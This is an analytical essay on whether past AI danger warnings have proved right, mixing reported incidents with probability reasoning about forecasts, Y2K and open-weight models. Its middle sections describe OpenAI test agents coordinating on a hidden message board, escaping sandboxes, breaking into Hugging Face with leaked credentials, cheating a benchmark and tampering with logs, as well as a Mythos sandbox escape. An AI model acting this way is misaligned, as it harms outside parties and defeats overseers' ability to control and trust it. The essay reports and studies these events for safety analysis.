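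Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues considered Mythos "pretty much what was expected". Critics have used such remarks to play down the announcement. The remarks are a reason to doubt that Mythos was a sudden break, but a model that experts expected can still be dangerous. If most specialists had expected a model like this, its arrival supports their forecasts.

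In April, Marcus bet that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say". He later made the charge of "scare, hype, release", based on the June sale of a version with safeguards, and added that the company's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime.

In April, Anthropic announced that it would first try out safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and then make models like Mythos widely available. The June release broadly followed that plan. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had said it would never release such a model. The June model also came with safeguards, so its release did not test the original warning.

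A better criticism of Anthropic is that it may have given defenders too little time. In April, 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Two months is a short time to repair thousands of them, and the benefit of withholding the model depends on how many the partners had repaired by June.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The test, called ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters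 it uses in its products. To contain them, it relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traced the behaviour back to May. During training, agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared server and had found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. The security staff who rebuilt it did not know about the earlier observations and wiped the messages without understanding what they were. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

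Over the next few days, agents searched outside services for solutions to the test. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity in its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its findings with the attack a day later.

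OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the analysis to the week from 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to a METR post republished in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The analysis was much less than a full independent inquiry and excluded the weeks in which the behaviour developed.

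Still, the investigators could describe the agents' conduct in detail. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's report. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results, and some tried to tamper with logs.

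OpenAI's explanation begins with the test, which included 198 tasks (22 per cent of the 898) that its models had never solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but public documents about ExploitGym indicated that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve any agent's score.

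Training had probably made this more likely. Reward hacking means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the reward. OpenAI found that it had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had then reinforced it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on others. OpenAI argued in its technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about the models customers use than about how OpenAI tested its models internally. OpenAI has since expanded its internal monitoring, but in October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat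 the new system and had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

### Whether OpenAI lost control

Many news outlets wrote that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to that phrase and to "loss of human control". Common Dreams quotes her as arguing that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". She added that very few people understood the limits of sandboxes.

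Much of the later evidence supports her account of the cause. OpenAI had instructed the models to attack software, removed safeguards and rewarded cheating in training. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had behaved fairly cautiously while working out what it could do.

Khlaaf's phrase "given access" is harder to defend. Nobody had given the agents access to the internet or to Hugging Face, and one agent's written reasoning about the attack included the words "arguably unauthorized". Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and, without being assigned to, collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Khlaaf did not have these details when she wrote.

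Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, writing that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm". This is compatible with Khlaaf's explanation, because a faulty reward is one way a company can lose control of a system. OpenAI did lose control in a limited sense. For 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, agents used unauthorised channels without the knowledge of the people responsible for them, and for part of that time they were inside another company's computers.

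OpenAI regained control soon after it noticed. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July and later locked away the research model's parameters. Warnings about human extinction concern systems that people can no longer stop, even when they know what is happening. The July incident did not test this, since OpenAI did not report trying and failing to shut down the agents.

The behaviour had precedents. Anthropic disclosed in April that an early version of Mythos had escaped from a sandbox and posted details of how it did so on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR had documented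 dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, because a company's own account of the motives behind an incident is hard to verify.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

While it investigated, OpenAI was preparing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above the "High" it had assigned to ChatGPT agent in biology. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI had gone from not ruling out the level to saying Astra had reached it in less than four weeks, whereas Anthropic's similar claim about Opus 4 and biological weapons had remained a precaution.

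The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of Astra's ability. Two days later, the company began a limited release in which the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers can use the full ability. If no large attack involving Astra follows, that will not show that the rating was wrong, because the restrictions may have prevented one.

### Which warnings have come true

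METR's and OpenAI's warnings were too vague to count as precise forecasts, but the testers of 2023 were right not to treat GPT-4's weak results as reassurance about its successors. Within three years, models could find previously unknown flaws, write exploits and carry out most of an attack.

Barnes deserves more credit, because she identified where the danger might appear. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. The attack counts as a miss for OpenAI, because its staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and the company did not act on what these events implied.

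The attack took a different form from the one METR had tested for. Kinniment and colleagues imagined a system that earns money and buys computers to run thousands of copies of itself, but in July OpenAI supplied the computers and the copies. Kinniment and colleagues also defined the dangerous ability without requiring a system to escape its developer's control, because they wanted to cover stolen or leaked models. The agents in July escaped their sandboxes without having shown that they could survive independently.

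Progress on self-copying is hard to judge. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page tracks a test of 86 tasks that an AI would need to do to replicate and persist on its own, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. The best score listed is 68 per cent, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the page had gone 13 months without an update. A model that can do two-thirds of the tasks separately may still almost never complete them in sequence, just as a model can fail a 32-step attack while succeeding at most of the steps. Newer models are probably better, but this score cannot show whether any of them could complete the whole sequence.

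Warnings of mass damage are also untested. After the Mythos announcement, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in The New York Times that if such a tool became widely available, the power to hack any major infrastructure system would be "available to every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country". The known incidents are much smaller. The espionage campaign led to a handful of break-ins, and the Hugging Face attack exposed some private data. But such tools have not become widely available, because Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their most capable models.

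That condition will eventually be met, whatever the companies do. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the abilities its agents had shown. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos and remove its safeguards, the restrictions will no longer explain a lack of large attacks. If a year or two then passes without a large attack, Friedman's warning will look like a false alarm, unless defenders have used the same models to fix the flaws first.

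## What harmless models tell us about the next one

A harmless release is evidence against a danger only if people had access to the dangerous ability, enough of them wanted to use it, and outsiders could have noticed the result. A year without a large attack would therefore be much stronger evidence that a model like Mythos is safe if anyone could download it than if Anthropic kept it on its own servers.

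Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much safeguards weaken the evidence from a year without visible harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. If it does and anyone can use it freely, the chance of visible harm within a year is 40 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is zero. A year without visible harm then lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or about 38 per cent. If safeguards cut the chance of harm from 40 to 4 per cent, the same year lowers the probability only to 0.96 / (0.96 + 1), or about 49 per cent. The observer has learned almost nothing about whether the model has the ability, though the year may be good evidence that the model is safe to sell with its safeguards.

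### The dispute over the year-2000 bug

The year-2000 bug (Y2K), which people often cite to defend past AI warnings, is a more doubtful example of precautions hiding a real danger than they usually admit. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent on preparing, perhaps 500 billion US dollars worldwide, was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, was also defending his own forecast, since he had been one of the few regular sceptics in his country's press before 2000.

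His best evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Governments in Eastern Europe had more pressing problems and ignored Y2K almost entirely. None of these countries had serious failures, and neither did American small businesses, many of which were not ready.

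The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the American preparations, defended the spending in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), but found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". The report offers four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how computerised or how well prepared other countries were. Latecomers did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had counted, partly with tools and lessons from those who had started early. Multinational companies fixed their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Emergency plans, such as switching to manual operation, worked better than expected. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that programmers' software patches went out worldwide, which protected countries such as South Korea and Russia that had done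 little themselves.

Quiggin had answers to some of this. Very poor countries may have had too few computers to be vulnerable, but Italy had plenty, and countries with older systems should have had the worst problems. He also asked why Australia had not waited, if latecomers could borrow other people's work. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but it can't apply to everyone, since somebody had to do the work that the latecomers borrowed.

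Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* objects that other countries did not really spend less, because Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per head as the United States. But Quiggin's comparison does not include those countries. According to the same Senate report that Slate took its list from, most analysts thought the United States spent more per head than Italy, Spain or Russia.

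The patches are a better reply, because they mean that Italy was never without precautions. A bank in Milan that ran American software could get the repaired version whatever the Italian government did. But a software company's patch could not repair programs that the bank had written itself, and old programs of that kind were a large part of the original worry. The comparison therefore shows that national campaigns mattered less than their organisers thought, but not what would have happened if nobody anywhere had fixed anything.

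Quiggin also argued that people could have predicted the lack of serious Y2K failures. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, since many accounting systems move into a new financial year early. That left nearly twice as many for later. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also none. This is slightly too strong. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, there was still a 37 per cent chance of seeing none (e^−1), and the expected number from 2000 onwards was about two. But if the expected number for 1999 was ten, the chance of seeing none was less than one in 20,000. By late 1999, anyone predicting the collapse of power grids and banks had good reason to reconsider.

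The Y2K bug was real. Surveys before the new year found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had glitches, and the companies had fixed nearly all of these without the public noticing. So the people who raised the alarm were right about the flaw but probably wrong about the scale of the damage. Nobody knows how wrong they were, because neither the Australian nor the American government seriously studied afterwards whether the spending had been worthwhile. Leon Kappelman, an information-systems professor who had worked on the preparations, guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent, but Slate's writer admitted that nobody could check this.

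Quiggin thought officials had little reason to check. Anyone who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would be blamed if something went wrong, while those who argued for a complete overhaul could credit the overhaul if nothing did. An AI developer that withholds a model is protected in the same way. Testing its claim to have prevented harm requires a comparison with places where nobody took the precaution.

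### Open weights as a test of old warnings

Language models offer a cleaner comparison than Y2K did. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and described it as competitive with GPT-4. Anyone with the hardware can remove its refusals, which makes it close to what John Burden worried about in 2023, a public model as capable as GPT-4 but without its safety training. No catastrophe has followed in more than two years, and OpenAI's filters can't be the reason, because they don't apply to Meta's model.

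How much the absence of harm shows depends on how often people attempt the harm in question. Spammers and fraudsters are active every day, so if free access to a GPT-4-class model had been enough to overwhelm email or online debate, two years would have been ample time to see it. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, so two years without an attack show much less. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1 per cent a year without useful AI help and 3 per cent with it, and we start with a 50 per cent probability that models of this class provide such help. Two years without an attack would lower that probability to 49 per cent. On these figures, it would take about 54 years without an attack to lower it to 25 per cent.

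Anyone who expected disaster soon after open models gave everyone GPT-4's abilities was therefore wrong. But the absence of a disaster is very little evidence about whether such a model slightly raises the risk of a rare attack. Laboratory trials like Active Site's provide much better evidence about that.

Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute for GPT-4 in other ways. A model with 405 billion parameters needs a server with several expensive processors, so most amateurs can't run it at home. Two models with similar average scores may not be equally good at chemistry or hacking. The test also comes late, since Llama 3.1 was released 16 months after GPT-4. The open models of 2024 can't be used to check a warning about Mythos.

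### Three calculations from one record

Suppose that GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all had a fair opportunity to cause a catastrophe and that none was capable of it. Three reasonable methods give three different probabilities that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is capable of causing one. Their inputs are illustrative, and none of the results is a forecast for Astra.

The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that every model has the same unknown probability p of being dangerous, and that before any release all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance that n models in a row are harmless is the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which comes to 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 models in a row it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure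 by the first gives the chance that the next model is harmless after n harmless ones, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it is dangerous is the remainder:

P(next model dangerous) = 1/(n + 2)

After four harmless models, this is 1/6, or 17 per cent.

With no models on record, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the first will be catastrophic, but nobody thought a catastrophe that likely with the first language model. The result also depends on what one counts as a model. Four generations of GPT give 17 per cent, but for the same history, a hundred releases from all companies would give 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

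A different method starts from the danger point, the unknown level of ability at which the harm becomes likely. Let F(x) be the probability, before any releases, that the danger point lies at or below level x. If models have reached level c without crossing the danger point, and the next model will be d points more capable, the chance that this step crosses it is

P(next step crosses the danger point) = [F(c + d) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)]

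The numerator is the probability that the danger point lies within the next step. The denominator is the probability that it lies anywhere above the present level, because the lower levels have proved harmless.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra 167. Suppose the score at which models become dangerous is equally likely to be anywhere from 120 to 220. Because GPT-5 is harmless, that threshold must be above 150, which leaves a range of 70 points. Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, so the chance that it has reached the threshold is 17/70, or 24 per cent.

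The last method assumes a constant risk, here 0.5 per cent, for each point of progress. The chance of crossing the danger point in 17 points is 1 − e^(−0.005 × 17), or about 8 per cent. GPT-5's record does not affect this result. A commenter on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and should still expect to need 20 more after any number of failures, including just before the 1 appears.

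The methods differ most in what they imply if Astra also turns out to be harmless and a further step of 17 points follows.

| Method | Chance for Astra | Chance for another equal step after a harmless Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 17% | 14% |
| Danger point between 120 and 220 | 24% | 32% |
| Constant risk per point | 8% | 8% |

Laplace's rule treats models as repeated draws from the same urn, so each harmless model makes the next look safer, however large the step between them. The other two methods place models on a scale, with each new model higher than any before it. If the danger point must lie below 220, each harmless model narrows the range where it could be, so the next step becomes riskier. A critic and a defender of AI warnings can therefore agree on every fact about the four models and still draw opposite conclusions.

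Much of the gap between 24 and 8 per cent arises because the danger-point calculation treats a catastrophe before 220 as certain, while the constant rate gives only a 30 per cent chance of one between 150 and 220. If we start instead with a 50 per cent chance that there is no danger point below 220, the result for Astra falls from 24 per cent to 10. GPT-5's harmlessness also raises the probability that there is no such point from 50 per cent to 59, so a harmless record does give this kind of reassurance, but less of it than Marcus implies.

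The danger-point formula also has a weakness, because the absence of harm so far does not prove that models have yet to reach the danger point. Harm is likely beyond that point but not certain, and models may have crossed it only recently or be past it but behind safeguards.

### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the farmer, because he has fed it every day of its life. One day the farmer wrings its neck instead. If the chicken had eaten safely on 100 mornings, Laplace's rule would have given a risk of 1/102 for the morning it died.

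The chicken learned from the wrong part of its experience. It counted the mornings on which it was fed when it should have tracked its weight, because each harmless feeding brought it closer to the weight at which farmers kill chickens. AI developers are in a similar position in one respect, since each successful release pays for a more capable successor.

The story proves less than people who tell it tend to suggest. A hen kept for eggs has the same run of good mornings as the chicken in the story, but she survives the season because the farmer has a different plan for her. We can't learn from the story which of the two birds GPT-6 Astra resembles. Anyone who argues that the next model is different needs a reason specific to that model, such as the leap in the ability to write exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

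### Coffee and drug doses

In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander addressed a looser kind of induction. A widely read thread had argued that fears about AI would prove unfounded because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to find a version of it that worked.

He found that a single example of a false panic can at most refute someone who claims to be completely certain that AI is dangerous, which few people do. If the example is meant to remind readers of many other false panics, the person using it would have to show that false panics are more common than ignored dangers, and there are plenty of ignored dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. A case picked at random from all past scares might shift someone's opinion slightly, but one that the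 arguer went looking for should hardly shift it at all, since everybody already knew that at least one such case existed.

Alexander acknowledged that his own side also argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of energy from nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong to call something impossible. In a postscript, Alexander added that even the coffee example was poor, because kings had correctly feared that coffee houses would breed revolution.

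His criticism refutes Sarah Guo's remark about trains and electricity, but it is weaker against the argument from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. These models are successive versions of one technology, and some of the same people issued the warnings, so they have much more in common with the next model than coffee does.

Alexander addressed that narrower argument later the same year in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against 250 milligrams, then 500, and the patient takes both doses without harm. Convinced that the doctor is a fraud, the patient takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. In Alexander's view, if something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now does not count as a failed prediction when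 it doesn't.

He did not think this excuses every repeated warning. How much credit people should lose depends on the probability they gave. In one of his examples, about Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, each new type of weapon has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under a rival theory. If each theory is initially 50 per cent likely to be true, three deliveries without a strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5 per cent, since 0.98^3 is 0.94. Someone who claims a 90 per cent chance each time should lose nearly all credibility after three failures, because if the claim were right, three deliveries would pass without a strike only once in a thousand tries (0.1^3).

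Alexander also distinguished risks that must rise from risks that need not. A drug becomes toxic at some dose, and an old man's chance of dying rises every year. But when a pundit says before each election that one party will now abolish democracy, that risk need not be higher than it was at the last election. Alexander grouped AI with the drug, because he would find it surprising if AI in 2500 still could not break into important systems or help terrorists.

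This is the weakest step in Alexander's essay. It makes it plausible that models will reach a danger point sometime in the next five centuries, which is compatible with a tiny risk from the next model. A drug's toxicity also stays the same, whereas the danger point for hacking can move. If software companies use models to repair their programs, a level of ability that would have been disastrous in 2026 may be tolerable in 2030. The danger point could also fall, because businesses that hand more work to AI agents give attackers more to damage. Alexander's argument is a reason not to ridicule low-probability warnings, but a lawmaker can't use it to judge how close current models are to the danger point.

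### No fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for a clear sign of danger will wait too long. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete forms while smoke slowly filled the room. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time. When real students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

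Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected no such alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with humans' broad range of abilities. There would be warning signs, but experts would always be able to dispute them, as they did when computers beat the world's best players at chess and Go.

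He also doubted that experts can tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. An expert who doesn't yet see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or 50 years away.

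If this is right, the calm before a dangerous model would look like calm at any other time, so it is poor evidence that the danger is far away. But Yudkowsky chose his examples for their surprising endings, which is the flaw Alexander found in the coffee argument. A fair sample would also include the scientists who correctly said that something was decades away, and Yudkowsky grants that there were many.

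The response to Mythos fits his prediction that people would always be able to dispute the warning signs. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws, Newport called the change incremental, and informed people could defend either view. But his essay treats AGI as a single event, whereas recent warnings mostly concern particular abilities, such as completing a 32-step attack on a network. Testers can agree beforehand on what would count as evidence of such an ability. Not everyone would act on the result, but it would leave much less to argue about than a victory at Go did.

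### Survival as evidence

The record has a further defect for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a model that had killed everyone. On this reasoning, Roose's remark that new systems keep not ending the world would be true for any surviving audience, however high the real risk had been.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. By the same logic, survival is a legitimate reason to favour theories on which survival was likely.

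The defect is less serious in practice because there is other evidence that the early models were harmless. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found that it couldn't. People would also survive smaller disasters and be able to report them. If a model able to kill everyone would probably be preceded by models that kill thousands or disable a country's hospitals, then the absence of such disasters is ordinary evidence against that danger. It isn't evidence against a danger that would arrive without smaller disasters first.

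### A warning that never expires

The strongest objection to all these defences is that people can repeat "the next one might be dangerous" for ever. If nothing happens at 220 on Epoch's index, someone who believes in the danger point can move the range to between 220 and 320 and recalculate. Critics could fairly ask what evidence would count against the claim. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked for a link to any prediction of AI danger that had been falsified, and another replied that on Alexander's argument a falsified prediction would not necessarily matter.

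It helps when warnings state a probability, because a forecaster who says only that a model "might" be dangerous loses no credibility when it proves harmless. Suppose one person gives each new generation of models a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, another gives it no chance, and an observer initially finds them equally believable. After ten harmless generations, the observer should put the first person's chance of being right at about 26 per cent. If that person had said 50 per cent each time, the figure would be about 6 per cent after only four generations. Even cautious warnings therefore lose credibility after enough harmless generations, but more slowly.

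Ten generations is too long for a lawmaker to wait, so a useful warning must be testable sooner. It should specify an ability, a test that would reveal it, a date, and what the forecaster or developer will do if the test finds nothing. Amodei's forecast to the Senate came closer than most because he named an ability and a period, but he didn't specify a test or what would follow if it found nothing.

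A better version might read, "By the end of 2027, the best available model, with its safeguards off, will at least double the share of beginners who complete the three core tasks in a repeat of Active Site's trial. If it does not, the developer will remove the extra biological safeguards from models no more capable than that one." In the 2025 trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

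Forecasters most often leave out the last element, the consequence. Some developers have adopted if-then commitments, which attach a safeguard to a result that shows danger. Fewer say which precaution they would drop after a result that doesn't. Without that second commitment, someone whose warning fails loses nothing and can issue another immediately. Anyone can still replace a refuted claim with a new one, but others will count the refuted claim when they score the forecaster.

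Sceptics can just as easily avoid making predictions that can be tested. At a conference, Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other made a prediction about scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require a reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. Both answers were useful because anyone could check them two years later. A critic who expects the next model to be harmless could likewise name the least impressive hacking or biology task they are confident it can't do.

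### Testing the model itself

Counting harmless releases means guessing what a model can do from what happened to other models, whereas a capability evaluation tests the model itself. The Y2K preparations show how far an indirect estimate can be from the result of direct tests. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into lifts, pipelines and other equipment would fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Those results came too late to save much of the money spent on preparations.

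Evaluations of AI models can move an estimate just as sharply, up or down. The danger-point calculation gave a probability of 24 per cent for Astra. If a test detects a dangerous ability 90 per cent of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, a clean result lowers that probability to about 4 per cent and an alarm raises it to 59 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate would fall to 4 per cent only after 23 harmless models in all.

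The error rates of real tests are unknown, and some of the errors are hard to estimate. A model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough. ARC's results for GPT-4 were only a lower limit on what the model could do, because ARC could not train it further for the tasks. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability, because a written test may measure something easier than the real task, as Active Site's trial suggested.

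Models can also distort the results. In the ExploitGym test, most of OpenAI's agents obtained the hidden text by cheating, so a high score would have been weak evidence of their skill at the intended tasks. A model that recognised a test could in principle hide an ability. Testers have some chance of catching these distortions only if they read the agents' reasoning and actions as well as the score.

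Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. None of OpenAI's lists of dangers for GPT-2 and GPT-3 included the large volume of commercial junk text, and ARC's tests of self-copying did not cover hundreds of agents coordinating on a hidden message board. Even a correct finding about what a model can do does not show whether anyone will use that ability. With GPT-2, the absence of observed misuse was a better guide to the immediate risk than Cornell's finding that readers believed the model's articles.

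Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation meant to measure how dangerous they were. The model mainly responsible was never released, so a count of harmless releases would have left it out.

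## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate

Nobody can test a model that hasn't been built, so lawmakers worried about the next generation have to rely on forecasts. They can choose between forecasters by checking how their earlier predictions turned out, but only if someone has scored all of those predictions, including the ones that nothing would happen.

### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score. For each question, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a model will pass a certain test this year, another gives 40 per cent, and the model passes:

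- First forecaster: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Second forecaster: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

The average over many questions is the forecaster's score. Lower is better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster needs both calibration and resolution to score well. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they consider 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If one of ten new models has a dangerous ability, a forecaster who gives each model a 10 per cent chance of having it is calibrated but has no resolution.

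| Forecaster | Probability of danger | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 90% for every model | 0.73 |
| Never worries | 0% for every model | 0.10 |
| Calibrated, no resolution | 10% for every model | 0.09 |
| Can tell models apart | 60% for the dangerous one, 5% for the others | 0.02 |

The forecaster who never warns scores almost as well as the calibrated one, despite missing the only dangerous model. If critics scored only warnings, this forecaster would have no errors, while the one who always warns would have nine. Critics therefore have to record forecasts of "no danger" and "no such ability" too. Even then, a good average Brier score is weak evidence that a forecaster can spot rare disasters, because it counts a missed catastrophe as one error among many.

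Predictions that AI models will lack an ability are sometimes wrong. In 2023, Taylor doubted that models would soon manage a type of word puzzle that people find easy. She marks that prediction as false in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review.

A raw hit rate is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander notes that a perfect record of predicting sunrise would not be impressive, so he compares forecasters with one another instead.

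### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In teams, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks wrote forecasts on the same questions and argued about them. They could earn money by persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument.

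Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute instead paid participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This slightly favours those who are less worried, but a person can be good at predicting colleagues' opinions and still misjudge the risk.

The two groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, their median is weaker evidence of what experts in general think.

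### AI progress since 2022

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
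| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but neither group did well. If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent each time. The comparison is harsh because the same progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

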